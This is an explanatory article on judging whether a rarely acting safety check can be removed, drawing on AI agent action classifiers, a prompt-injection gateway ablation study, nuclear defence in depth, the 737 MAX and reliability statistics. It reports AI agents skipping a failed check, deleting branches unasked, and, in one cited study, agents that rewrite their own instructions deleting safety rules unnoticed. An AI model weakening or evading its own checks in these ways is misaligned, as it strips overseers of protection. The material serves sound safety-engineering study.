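# When ablation evidence justifies removing a redundant safety check

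## The argument for removing a check that rarely acts

A safety check is any step that can stop or escalate an action that appears unsafe. Examples include an automatic shutdown in a chemical plant, a second signature on a large payment, and a classifier that screens requests to an AI model. Systems that could do serious harm usually have several checks, so that one can catch what another misses. Each check costs money, adds delay, and sometimes stops a safe action.

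Operators who review the records of a system with redundant safety checks often find that one check almost never changes the outcome. Some switch it off for a trial, see no difference, and propose removing it. That may be sensible or a serious mistake, and the same records can be consistent with either.

### A pharmacist and a coding agent

A pharmacist who fills a prescription also checks it, and can ask the doctor about a wrong dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. *Pharmaceutical interventions on prescriptions in Norwegian community and hospital pharmacies* covers 15 pharmacies, where pharmacists made an intervention of potential clinical importance on 2,262 of 275,339 prescriptions, or 0.8%. In the community pharmacies, the rate was 0.5%. Pharmacists changed far more prescriptions, but mostly to swap in a cheaper generic drug or to sort out a technicality.

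The 0.8% approximates an override rate, which is the share of all decisions that a check changes, given the other checks in place. It is not exact because a nurse or the patient might have noticed some of the same errors. The relevant quantity for safety is the number of demands, which are occasions when harm would follow unless some check acted. The Norwegian counts do not show how many prescriptions were demands, because they leave out errors the pharmacists missed and may include corrected errors that would have hurt nobody.

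The AI case in this section is a gate that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, and each action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, is a tool call. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the gate that the AI company Anthropic built for its coding agent. File reads and edits inside the user's project run freely. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first pass clears or flags each action, and only flagged actions get a slower second pass with reasoning. In one of the company's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent starts deleting branches on the remote server, which the user may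 not have meant. In another, a software release fails a preliminary check and the agent retries with an option that skips the check.

OpenAI has a similar gate for its own coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent has limited permissions. The other 720 went to the reviewing model, which denied 7, or 0.07% of all actions. But when the team tested it on synthetic cases of an overeager agent, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, it denied 90.3% of them. The reviewer denies little in daily use because the agent rarely proposes anything that needs stopping.

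Synthetic tests may make a check look more effective than it is in real use. Anthropic measured its classifier's miss rate, the share of cases it should stop but doesn't, at 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% on 52 overeager actions from real sessions. The classifier is still far from useless, because it caught about five-sixths of the real actions.

A unique catch is a demand that one check stops and every other check in the system misses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides data for counting unique catches directly. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the classifier blocked 937 of them. The testers had 6 unique catches and the classifier had 800, while both checks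 stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. The joint miss rate, the share of demands that all checks miss, was about 10%.

### What an ablation is

An ablation is an experiment that disables or replaces one part of a system to see what changes. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), which describes an architecture for letting models act in business software, sets out the usual way to interpret one. The experimenter switches off a single safety layer, compares the result with that of the full system, and treats the difference as the layer's contribution.

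*SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety system for small language models, shows how the usual reading of an ablation can go wrong. When the full system was tested on 400 harmful prompts from a public test set, one prompt (0.25%) got a harmful result. Switching off the check on the model's output left that figure unchanged, which would usually be taken to mean that the check contributed nothing. But switching off only the input check raised the figure to 27 prompts (6.75%), and switching off both raised it to 66 (16.5%). The output check could therefore stop about 39 prompts that the input check normally dealt with first. According to the paper, this test set mainly exercises the input check, and the output check was tested separately on its other job, catching false and unfaithful answers.

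### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Designers overlap safety checks on purpose, so that the failure of one does not lead to harm. This practice is called defence in depth. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how the practice developed in the nuclear industry. Engineers first placed several physical barriers between radioactive material and the environment, and later added further layers to protect the barriers. The result has five levels. The first prevents abnormal operation, and the second detects failures and brings the plant back under control. The third uses safety systems to handle the accidents that the designers planned for, the fourth limits severe accidents, and the fifth is the emergency response outside the plant. Each level acts when the one before it fails, and the group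 calls the independence of the levels a key element.

A layer in such a scheme may go decades without acting. Most nuclear plants have never needed their off-site emergency response, but few people would abolish it for that reason.

The best-known picture of the idea is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason presents in *Human error* (2000). Each layer of defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that, unlike those in real cheese, are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reviews the model's history and its critics' objections. Reason also explains that people undervalue working defences because success rarely draws attention, and he borrows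 a description of reliability as "a dynamic non-event".

AI developers have adopted both the term and the picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares layered safeguards for AI with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone but which together cut infections substantially. How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate the two extremes for ten layers that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if the failures coincide perfectly, in which case nine of the layers add nothing.

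### The removal argument

The case for removing a rarely acting check runs as follows.

1. The check rarely changes decisions.
2. Therefore it prevents little harm.
3. Therefore its cost is wasted.
4. Therefore it should go.

An operator can settle the first step by counting overrides in the records. A block is an override only if it changed the outcome, meaning that no other check would have blocked the same action. The operator therefore needs every check's verdict on every action, including actions that an earlier check had already stopped.

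The second step goes from a share of decisions to an amount of harm. This requires different evidence, because nearly all decisions are harmless whatever the check does. The operator must know how many dangerous cases there were and how many of them only this check stopped. Ordinary traffic contains few dangerous cases and nobody has labelled them, so both AI companies planted or generated their own.

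A check's override rate can be a poor measure of its usefulness. In normal use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, while OpenAI's reviewing model denies about 1% of the actions that reach it. In tests, human testers stopped 13.6% of the planted commands, and the reviewing model stopped 90.3% of its synthetic ones. The test cases were different, so the size of the gap means little, but the check that stopped fewer actions in normal use stopped a much larger share in testing.

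### Two checks and a million actions

A hypothetical system handles 1,000,000 actions a month, of which 100 are harmful. Check X stops 90 of the harmful actions. Check Y runs second and stops 9 of the remaining 10, so one harmful action a month gets through. Neither check blocks anything harmless.

Y changes 9 decisions in a million. If the operator removes it, the harm rises from 1 action a month to 10.

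Now suppose that Y misses exactly the same 10 cases as X. Y then changes no decisions, and 10 harmful actions get through every month with or without it, so removing it does no harm in these cases.

| Per month | Y stops 9 of the 10 that X misses | Y misses the same 10 as X |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful actions that X stops | 90 | 90 |
| Decisions that Y changes | 9 | 0 |
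| Override rate of Y | 0.0009% | 0% |
| Harm with Y in place | 1 | 10 |
| Harm after removing Y | 10 | 10 |

On a monthly report both override rates would probably appear as 0.00%. Yet in one case Y prevents 90% of the harm that would otherwise remain, and in the other it prevents none. The reason is visible when one writes the override rate as a product:

override rate of Y = (share of actions that are harmful) × (share of those that X misses) × (share of X's misses that Y stops)

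For the first case this is 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.000009. The first two factors describe how rare harmful actions are and how well X works, and they cap the result, so even a perfect Y would change only 10 decisions in a million. Only the third factor depends on how good Y is, and it is 0.9 in the first case and 0 in the other. An operator who sees a tiny override rate learns only that at least one of the three factors is small, and in a reasonably safe system the first two always are.

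Real checks also block harmless actions, which makes the count even harder to interpret. Anthropic found that its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real traffic. At that rate, Y would wrongly block about 4,000 of the million actions while rightly blocking 9. Its override rate would no longer look negligible, but almost all of the overrides would be mistakes, and the rate would still provide almost no information about the harm that Y prevents.

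### From little harm to removal

The third step of the argument requires the cost of the check and the severity of the harm to be in comparable units. Suppose Y costs one cent per action, or $10,000 a month. With nine unique catches, it pays for itself if the average harmful action would do more than about $1,100 of damage. Whether it would depends on the actions. When Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, a 0 was something like overwriting a scratch file and a 7 was deleting rows from a live company database. Preventing nine database deletions is very probably worth $10,000, but preventing nine scratch-file overwrites is not. Irreversible damage may also be confined to a small part of the traffic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An average over all actions therefore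 leaves out most of what the operator needs to know.

Sometimes a check demands too much of people to be worth keeping. In the OpenAI snapshot, requiring a person to approve every action outside the sandbox would have interrupted the user 720 times, compared with 3 interruptions when a model reviewed the actions. Anthropic's testers added only 6 catches to the classifier's 937. These figures are a much better argument against asking people to approve every command than the fact that they approve 97% of them, because they measure how often the check interrupts people and how many problems it alone catches. However, the catch counts come from one study with planted commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

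The fourth step is to predict that X will keep working and that next year's cases will resemble this year's. The operator needs reason to think so, since a check that stops nothing now may matter when conditions change. The operator also needs to have considered less drastic options than removal, such as running Y only on the riskier actions, much as both companies' gates already skip the routine ones.

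In 2013 the US Supreme Court in effect ended preclearance, the rule that certain states and localities needed federal approval before changing their voting procedures. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent, quoted in Haygood (2013), contains a well-known reply to this kind of argument. She wrote that ending preclearance was like "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". Her reply works well against someone who argues that a check is unnecessary because no harm has occurred. It works less well against an operator who points to a low override rate, which shows that the check itself has rarely acted. That operator still has to find out whether unsafe cases are rare or whether another check is catching them first.

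Nuclear practice has a rule for the second possibility. The IAEA report states that the existence of several elements of defence in depth does not justify continued operation without one of them. The rule applies to a plant running while a safeguard is out of action, and it does not forbid a considered redesign. But it does rule out removing a safeguard simply because others remain.

Software can now remove checks on the same grounds without anyone making the argument. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied AI agents that rewrite their own instructions and keep a change if it scores better on a batch of tasks. When the agents deleted one safety rule while another still blocked the harm, almost no new harm appeared, and some of the acceptance tests let repeated deletions through.

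## What switching a check off measures

In the earlier example, check X stops 90 harmful actions a month and check Y stops 9. Y runs second and receives only what X lets through, so its lower count doesn't show that it is the one to remove. Suppose Y alone would also stop 90 of the 100 harmful actions, including 81 of the 90 that X stops. If the operator swaps the order, Y stops 90 and X stops 9.

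| Per month | X runs first | Y runs first |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that X stops | 90 | 9 |
| Harmful actions that Y stops | 9 | 90 |
| Harm with both in place | 1 | 1 |
| Harm after removing X | 10 | 10 |
| Harm after removing Y | 10 | 10 |

If a log credits each block to the check that made it, whichever check runs second will look redundant, even though removing either check would reduce protection equally. A trial removal corrects this error because it compares what the whole system does with and without the check.

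The comparison is simple here because any action that X no longer stops goes on to Y. In many real systems, the earlier checks also determine which cases a later check receives, and further rules determine what effect its verdict can have. "We switched it off and nothing changed" can then describe several experiments, whose results can be very different.

### The BARBICAN gateway

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, compared these experiments on BARBICAN, a gateway their own group built to protect AI agents from prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a document or an error message, hoping the model will follow them. BARBICAN sits between the model and its tools. Fixed rules catch the obvious attacks, and a semantic layer compares each input with known categories of attack. Borderline inputs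 go to a small neural classifier, the arbitrator. The gateway fails closed, meaning it blocks any input that remains unresolved.

The test set had 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The complete gateway caught 10,084 of the 12,500 attacks and blocked 520 harmless prompts. The arbitrator received 7,453 prompts, of which 96.8% were attacks. The gateway blocked every prompt the arbitrator judged malicious and released those it judged benign only if they met further conditions. Of the 1,342 prompts the arbitrator judged benign, the gateway released 12 and blocked 1,330.

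### Four kinds of ablation

**Deletion** switches the check off. Someone then has to decide what happens to the cases that the check would have received, and the answer can matter more than the check itself. The study compared three possibilities:

- The gateway treats the arbitrator's cases as allowed and passes them on. A later step blocked 6,767 of them again, and the gateway released the other 686. It had already released 12 of those in the normal run, so 674 decisions changed.
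- The gateway leaves the cases unresolved, and blocks them unless a release rule applies. This changed 135 decisions.
- The gateway uses its own fallback for an unavailable arbitrator, which treats every case as malicious. This changed 12 decisions.

The first way of deleting the arbitrator lost 673 correct decisions. The third gained 12, because the 12 prompts that the arbitrator had let through were all attacks. Two operators could therefore both report removing the arbitrator, when one had seriously weakened protection and the other had slightly improved it.

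**Constant substitution** leaves the check in place but fixes its verdict. The same cases reach the check and the same rules apply to its answer, so any difference comes from the verdicts alone. With the arbitrator fixed to "malicious", 12 decisions changed, all for the better. With it fixed to "benign", the gateway released 152 prompts, all attacks. These runs are the two extremes, so the arbitrator's verdicts could change at most 152 of 25,000 decisions, or 0.6%.

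**Repair** corrects a fault in the check and changes nothing else. The arbitrator had such a fault. A wrong setting garbled its input, putting meaningless markers between the words and lengthening one text from 29 tokens (the units in which a language model reads text) to 51. Given one attack and one harmless prompt from the borderline group, the faulty arbitrator rated the attack as more suspicious only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. After the repair it did so 79% of the time, but the gateway released 53 attacks instead of 12. The repaired arbitrator judged about twice as many prompts benign, and most of those verdicts were still wrong because nearly everything it received was an attack.

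**Transplant** puts a different, stronger check in the same place. The researchers used Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier that ranked the borderline pairs correctly about 92% of the time. It correctly recognised 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway released none of them, and only 16 decisions changed overall. Putting the same classifier in the semantic layer, which helps decide what the arbitrator receives, changed 1,015 decisions. The share of attacks caught rose from 80.7% to 81.3%, and the share of harmless prompts blocked fell from 4.2% to 3.7%.

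### Why a better classifier changed so little

The explanation is a bound that depends on where a check sits and hardly at all on how good it is. Let B be the set of inputs that reach the check, and let A be the part of B that the system would release after a benign verdict. For an input in B but outside A, a malicious verdict leads to a block. A benign verdict leaves the input unresolved, and a system that fails closed then blocks it too. Two versions of the check can therefore produce different outcomes only for inputs in A, which gives three limits:

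- decisions that a change of verdicts can alter ≤ number of inputs in A
- correct decisions gained over a constant "malicious" ≤ number of harmless inputs in A
- correct decisions gained over the better of the two constants ≤ the smaller of the number of harmless inputs and the number of attacks in A

For BARBICAN's arbitrator, the limits were 152, 0 and 0. The borderline group included 237 harmless prompts, but the release conditions excluded all of them, so even a perfect classifier could not have released any.

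The bound is exact only if the release rules use nothing from the check except its verdict, the check does not affect inputs that never reach it, and the system carries nothing over from one input to the next. A gateway that locks out a user after several suspicious requests would violate the last condition, so the bound would not apply to it.

BARBICAN is an extreme case, and deletion misleads less elsewhere. The researchers also simulated a gateway made of public classifiers. In that gateway, 48% of the 3,541 borderline prompts were attacks, and a benign verdict could release 1,231 harmless ones. The arbitrator made 519 more correct decisions than the better constant. Deletion changed 2,253 or 1,288 decisions, depending on what happened to the inputs, and the two constants changed 1,288 and 721. When the researchers moved the borderline group so that at least 97% of it was attacks, even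 a perfect arbitrator could gain at most 80 decisions in 3,000.

The main measurements come from one system, and its developers' own generator produced 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts. In a separate set drawn from public collections, the borderline group was much more mixed, with 44% attacks. The transplanted classifier correctly classified 114 prompts in that group as harmless, but the gateway still blocked all of them. The release conditions were therefore enough to prevent the arbitrator from having any effect, even when the traffic was less lopsided.

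Moving the best classifier to the front does not always help, because a check with more influence can also do more damage when it is wrong. In the simulated gateway, putting a different classifier first raised the share of attacks caught from 91% to 94% on the main prompts but cut it from 94% to 63% on the separate set.

### What an ablation report needs

Most published ablations do not give enough information to apply the bound. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection and found that 16 had been evaluated by removing or isolating layers. No study fixed a layer's verdict to a constant or reported what share of the traffic reaching a later layer was malicious. Only one fully stated what happened to a layer's inputs when the layer was deleted. The 19 are a sample and the survey was not systematic, but many teams made the same basic omissions.

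The study asks for three things in any report on a check that receives only selected traffic:

1. The share of its inputs that are attacks, how many of its inputs a benign verdict could release, and how many of those are harmless.
2. What happened to its inputs when it was off, and which outcomes count as a block.
3. A run with its verdict fixed each way, beside every deletion. If a stronger check exists, the report should also include a run with that one in its place.

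The researchers also built an automatic test of this idea that engineers can run whenever they change the software. It runs the benchmark on the normal system, then again with the check always returning "benign". The second run shows which inputs the check could release. Always returning "malicious" needs no third run, because it would block everything that reaches the check. The test then determines whether the real check makes significantly more correct decisions than each of these fixed verdicts. If the check could release at least 25 harmless inputs, the test also compares it with random verdicts. A check that fails the test blocks deployment of the new version, unless the engineers have declared that check redundant.

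To evaluate the automatic test, the researchers introduced faults into 42 configurations of the simulated gateway. One fault closed the release rule, so benign verdicts had no effect. The automatic test detected this fault in all 42 configurations. A test for a drop in overall accuracy detected it in 20. A monitor of the classifier's performance detected it in none, because the classifier was working correctly. The performance monitor did better than the automatic test on faults inside the classifier, so engineers would want both.

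A fault of the first kind arose during BARBICAN's development. In early versions, the arbitrator could have released 3,309 harmless prompts. The developers then cleaned up the gateway's memory of known attacks, which had come to include entries from the test set. The share of harmless prompts blocked fell from 65% to 4%, and the number that the arbitrator could release fell to zero. The cleanup had improved the gateway but cut off the arbitrator, and the overall accuracy figures did not show this.

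### Unnecessary, broken or disconnected

A check that never changes an outcome may be unnecessary, broken or disconnected. An unnecessary check works, but either the cases it would stop do not occur or other checks stop them. A broken check fails to detect bad cases. A disconnected check detects them, but its result cannot change what the system does.

Deletion gives the same result for all of them, but two other tests can tell them apart. The first is to give the check a known bad case and look at its verdict. The second is to force the verdict each way and look at what the system does.

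| The check is | Recognises a planted bad case | Forcing its verdict changes the outcome | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary | Yes | Yes | Consider removing it |
| Broken | No | Yes | Repair it, then measure again |
| Disconnected | Yes | No | Reconnect it, or decide deliberately to do without it |

A check can have both faults at once. BARBICAN's arbitrator did, which is why repairing it gained nothing.

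Removing a broken or disconnected check does not immediately make the system less safe, because the system has already lost that protection. But if the designers were relying on it, the operator has found a gap, and removing the check would make the gap permanent.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a disconnected check of this sort, according to the US House Transportation Committee's final report. Two sensors measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, and a standard alert should warn the pilots if their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. In 2015, a supplier's software fix for another feature also tied the alert to an optional display. Boeing tested and accepted the fix without noticing this change. The alert then worked on fewer than 20% of the aircraft, and on the rest the lack of a warning looked the same as agreement between the sensors.

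Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017 and put off the repair until 2020. The two aircraft that crashed, in 2018 and 2019, both received faulty sensor data, and neither had a working alert. Boeing and the US aviation regulator maintained that the alert was not critical to safety, while the Indonesian investigators of the first crash concluded that its absence had left the crew less aware of their situation. Whether the alert would have changed the outcome is uncertain. But the alert could not sound on aircraft with the fault, so no one could have judged its value from how rarely it sounded there.

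*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor that reads what an AI agent system sends to its user and looks for errors that appear plausible. The monitor raised no alarms during 26 days of shadow mode, in which it recorded verdicts without acting on them, or during 12 recorded days of live operation. Wu reported the precision of the live alarms, the share that were correct, as undefined rather than perfect, even though there were no false alarms.

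The monitor was disconnected in two places, and neither was visible in the quiet record. Before the monitor went live, Wu checked the setting meant to activate it and found that the program never loaded that setting, so "on" would have left the monitor in shadow mode indefinitely. Then, on the first live day, an audit found that the software added the monitor's verdicts to the record only after preparing the material for scoring. The daily reports carried a label stating that the verdicts affected the scores, but the scores were identical to those in shadow mode.

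Wu's system once ran 67 checks for months that executed empty strings and so tested nothing. Its developers now disable each of the monitor's detectors in turn and feed the monitor a past failure that the detector should catch. If the monitor still catches the failure, the detector contributes nothing to that case. The monitor missed all six failures when their detectors were off, as it should if each detector contributes. Disabling a detector while testing a known failure is much more informative than disabling it on ordinary traffic. But the test applies only to known kinds of failure, and the same detectors caught none of four new kinds.

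### Log replay, shadow mode and live removal

An operator can run an ablation on old records, beside the working system, or on the working system itself.

Log replay recalculates past outcomes as if the check had been absent. It takes few resources and puts nobody at risk. It fails when removing the check would have changed what later parts of the system did, since the log contains only what they did with the check present. BARBICAN therefore sent all 25,000 prompts through the working gateway for every experiment, because replaying stored results would have held fixed the stage whose response it was trying to measure.

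Logs also don't show what would have happened if a blocked action had gone ahead. The payments company Stripe cannot find out whether it was right to block a payment as fraudulent, according to the abstract of a talk at a PyData conference. Manapat, in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, recommends introducing some randomness into the live system. If the company lets through a small random sample of suspicious payments, it can see how many were honest. A payments company can accept a little fraud to learn this, but an operator whose check prevents the deletion of live databases should run the blocked commands on a copy.

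Shadow mode uses current traffic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for safety-critical systems as a step between simulation and a limited live trial. Developers mostly use it for new checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran a new safeguard this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. A first check that needed little computation sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second that needed more, and the safeguard flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Such figures are good evidence of the computation required and the burden on users, but they do not show how many attacks the safeguard would stop. The team investigated that separately, with more than 1,700 hours of deliberate attempts to defeat it.

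Putting a check that is already in use into shadow mode removes its protection, just as deleting it would. It is safer to leave the full system in control, run a copy in parallel with the check removed, and record which actions the copy would have allowed.

Neither log replay nor shadow mode shows how people and models would react to the change. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* gives an example from a business application in which a language model carried out users' requests. With all the safety layers on, the system completed 23 of 25 tasks. With permission filtering, validation and confirmation switched off, it completed 17 and twice changed the wrong customer's records. The application's own back-end checks caught most of the other violations.

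The drop occurred partly because the layers also gave the model useful information. When a user asked for a new client record without giving enough details, the validation layer listed the missing fields, and the model asked the user for them. Without that layer, the model received only a general error message and guessed, succeeding on the third attempt. A count of blocked actions would not have included this benefit. The experiment was small, with one trial per task, and switched off all three layers together, so it does not establish how much each one contributed.

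Live removal captures such reactions, but it exposes people to whatever the check was stopping. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied four accidental removals in 2011, when ClueBot NG, a program that reverts vandalism on Wikipedia, went down for days or weeks. Other editors and tools eventually reverted the bad edits, but reverting took almost twice as long overall. Counting only the vandalism that survived would have made the bot look redundant, although readers were seeing vandalised pages for longer. An operator planning a live trial should therefore measure delay and extra work as well as final outcomes.

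A live trial with no incidents can also mislead because too few situations called for the check, and its result holds only while the other checks stay in place. If the check was the only part of the system that noticed a certain kind of harm, nobody records those cases once it is off, and the trial appears to show no harm. The operator can avoid this by keeping the check running in shadow mode during the trial and having someone follow up every action it would have stopped.

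## How much data the conclusion needs

Evidence about a check's protective value grows with the number of demands, not the amount of traffic. Suppose Y, the second check in the earlier example, changes nothing in five million actions. That record contains about 500 demands if one action in 10,000 is harmful, but about five if one in a million is.

### The rule of three

Suppose Y has made no unique catch in n demands, and let p be its chance of making one on any given demand. The chance of such a blank record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the one for which

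(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for any n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure.

If Y makes no unique catch in 3,000 demands, its unique-catch rate is probably below 0.1%. But if one action in 10,000 is harmful, collecting those demands takes 30 million actions. Someone must also identify every harmful action, because an unrecognised catch looks like a false alarm. If Y wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as Anthropic's classifier did, the record contains about 120,000 false alarms. At a unique-catch rate of 0.1%, about three unique catches would be hidden among them.

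Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how much harm already gets through. Missing another 0.1% of demands raises the harm by a tenth if all the checks together already miss 1%, but multiplies it by eleven if they miss only 0.01%.

The rule also assumes that the demands are independent and alike. Five hundred copies of the same attack count for little more than one demand, since a check that stops one copy will probably stop them all.

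Putting the limit into a cost calculation can mislead operators, because 3/n is the highest plausible rate, not the most likely one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such a cautious figure can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using the full range of plausible values along with whatever else is known. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when several such limits are combined, and that comparisons between options can become incoherent. For example, an operator might have to choose between removing Y, which had no unique catch in 300 demands, and removing another check, which had none in 3,000. The limits are 1% and 0.1%, so Y looks ten times as valuable only because it has less data.

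### A year without a catch

Many systems meet very few demands. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that X misses 10% of demands and Y stops 90% of those, but that there is only one demand a month. Y then has a 9% chance each month of catching something X misses. Even though Y cuts the harm tenfold, the chance that it makes no such catch in a year is 0.91¹², or about 32%.

| Months without a unique catch | Chance of this if Y's true rate is 9% | Highest plausible rate (95% limit) |
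|---|---|---|
| 12 | 32% | 22% |
| 24 | 10% | 12% |
| 32 | 5% | 9% |
| 60 | 0.3% | 5% |

Switching Y off for a year is hardly more informative. X alone would have a 28% chance of stopping all twelve demands, in which case the operator would conclude that nothing had gone wrong without Y.

### The limits of operating experience

An operator who removes a safety check has to show that the remaining checks fail rarely enough without it. When a failure could kill many people, the tolerable rate may be one in a million demands or lower. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million demands without a failure.

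Two papers from 1993 set out how far operating experience can support such claims. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing. The observer should give it an even chance of running for the same time again, so 1,000 hours without failure supports a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and nothing much stronger. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

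Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for one failure.

Redundancy does not remove the difficulty. In another of their examples, each version of a program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might take this as proof of independence.

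These are extreme requirements, and most operators need far less. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They argued that what testing can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the money available, and that they had not set a fixed numerical limit, as was commonly thought. But they found that some requirements had become stricter without matching progress in testing. The protection system for a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the earlier Sizewell B plant.

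### What prior evidence can add

An assessor with other good evidence about a system needs less operating experience. But when the target is strict, most of the assessor's confidence has to come from that other evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor must essentially believe that the system meets this target before the test begins.

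Bayesian statistics makes the role of such beliefs explicit. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Critics can fairly object that the assessor made up most of the prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a reply to that objection. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the assessor specifies only the parts of the prior that earlier evidence supports. The result is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those parts gives after n demands without failure. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), this result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

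The same calculation works for a redundant check. Suppose Y is a list of forbidden commands, and a code review finds that X's rules already cover everything on it. If the review is right, Y can never make a unique catch. The operator has 90% confidence in the review, and wants 95% confidence that Y's unique-catch rate is at most 0.1%. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above 0.1%, since higher rates would soon produce a catch and reveal themselves. After n demands with no unique catch, the operator's confidence is

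0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

Confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1% reaches 95% after 747 demands, about a quarter of what the rule of three requires. If the operator has only 50% confidence in the review, it takes 2,943 demands. With no prior evidence, no number of demands is enough, because in the worst case the prior is concentrated entirely on a failure probability just above 0.1%.

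The method leaves open what counts as good prior evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes work that starts from some confidence that a system has no faults and some confidence that it is very reliable. Proofs and careful design mostly support the confidence that there are no faults, which Littlewood and Strigini call the probability of perfection. The prior evidence must also predate the operating record. An operator who becomes confident because Y has been quiet for a year cannot also use that year as the test.

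Past success with similar decisions adds less confidence than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula in which a method that has worked n times out of n has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of working next time, if the observer began with no opinion about it. For an operator who has removed five checks without harm, the formula gives a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, that the sixth removal is harmless, and even this assumes that the six cases are alike.

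### "No significant difference"

Operators who compare a system with and without a check often report no significant difference. This means chance alone could fairly easily have produced a difference as large as the one they saw. When demands are few, chance can produce very large differences, so a small trial will usually give this result whatever the check does.

At the rates in the example above, 30 demands with Y in place would typically produce no harmful outcomes, and 30 without it would produce three. The standard test for small samples gives p = 0.24 for this result, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The operator could truthfully report no significant difference after removing Y, even though Y prevents 90% of the harm.

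A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the proposed change. It works as follows:

1. Before the trial, the experimenters decide how much worse the new arrangement may be. This is the margin.
2. They run both arrangements and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between them, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data.
3. They accept the new arrangement only if the whole interval is within the margin.

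A small trial fails because its interval is wide, so a lack of data now counts against removal. The margin is a judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable in return for the savings, so statistics cannot determine it. The experimenters must fix it in advance, since anyone who has seen the result can choose a margin that it satisfies.

### The MASAI trial

In many European breast screening programmes, a second radiologist reads every mammogram as a redundant check, although nearly all mammograms are normal and radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over most of the second reader's work.

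*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. It also marked suspicious areas on the images with scores of 8 or more. One radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which cut the number of readings by 44%.

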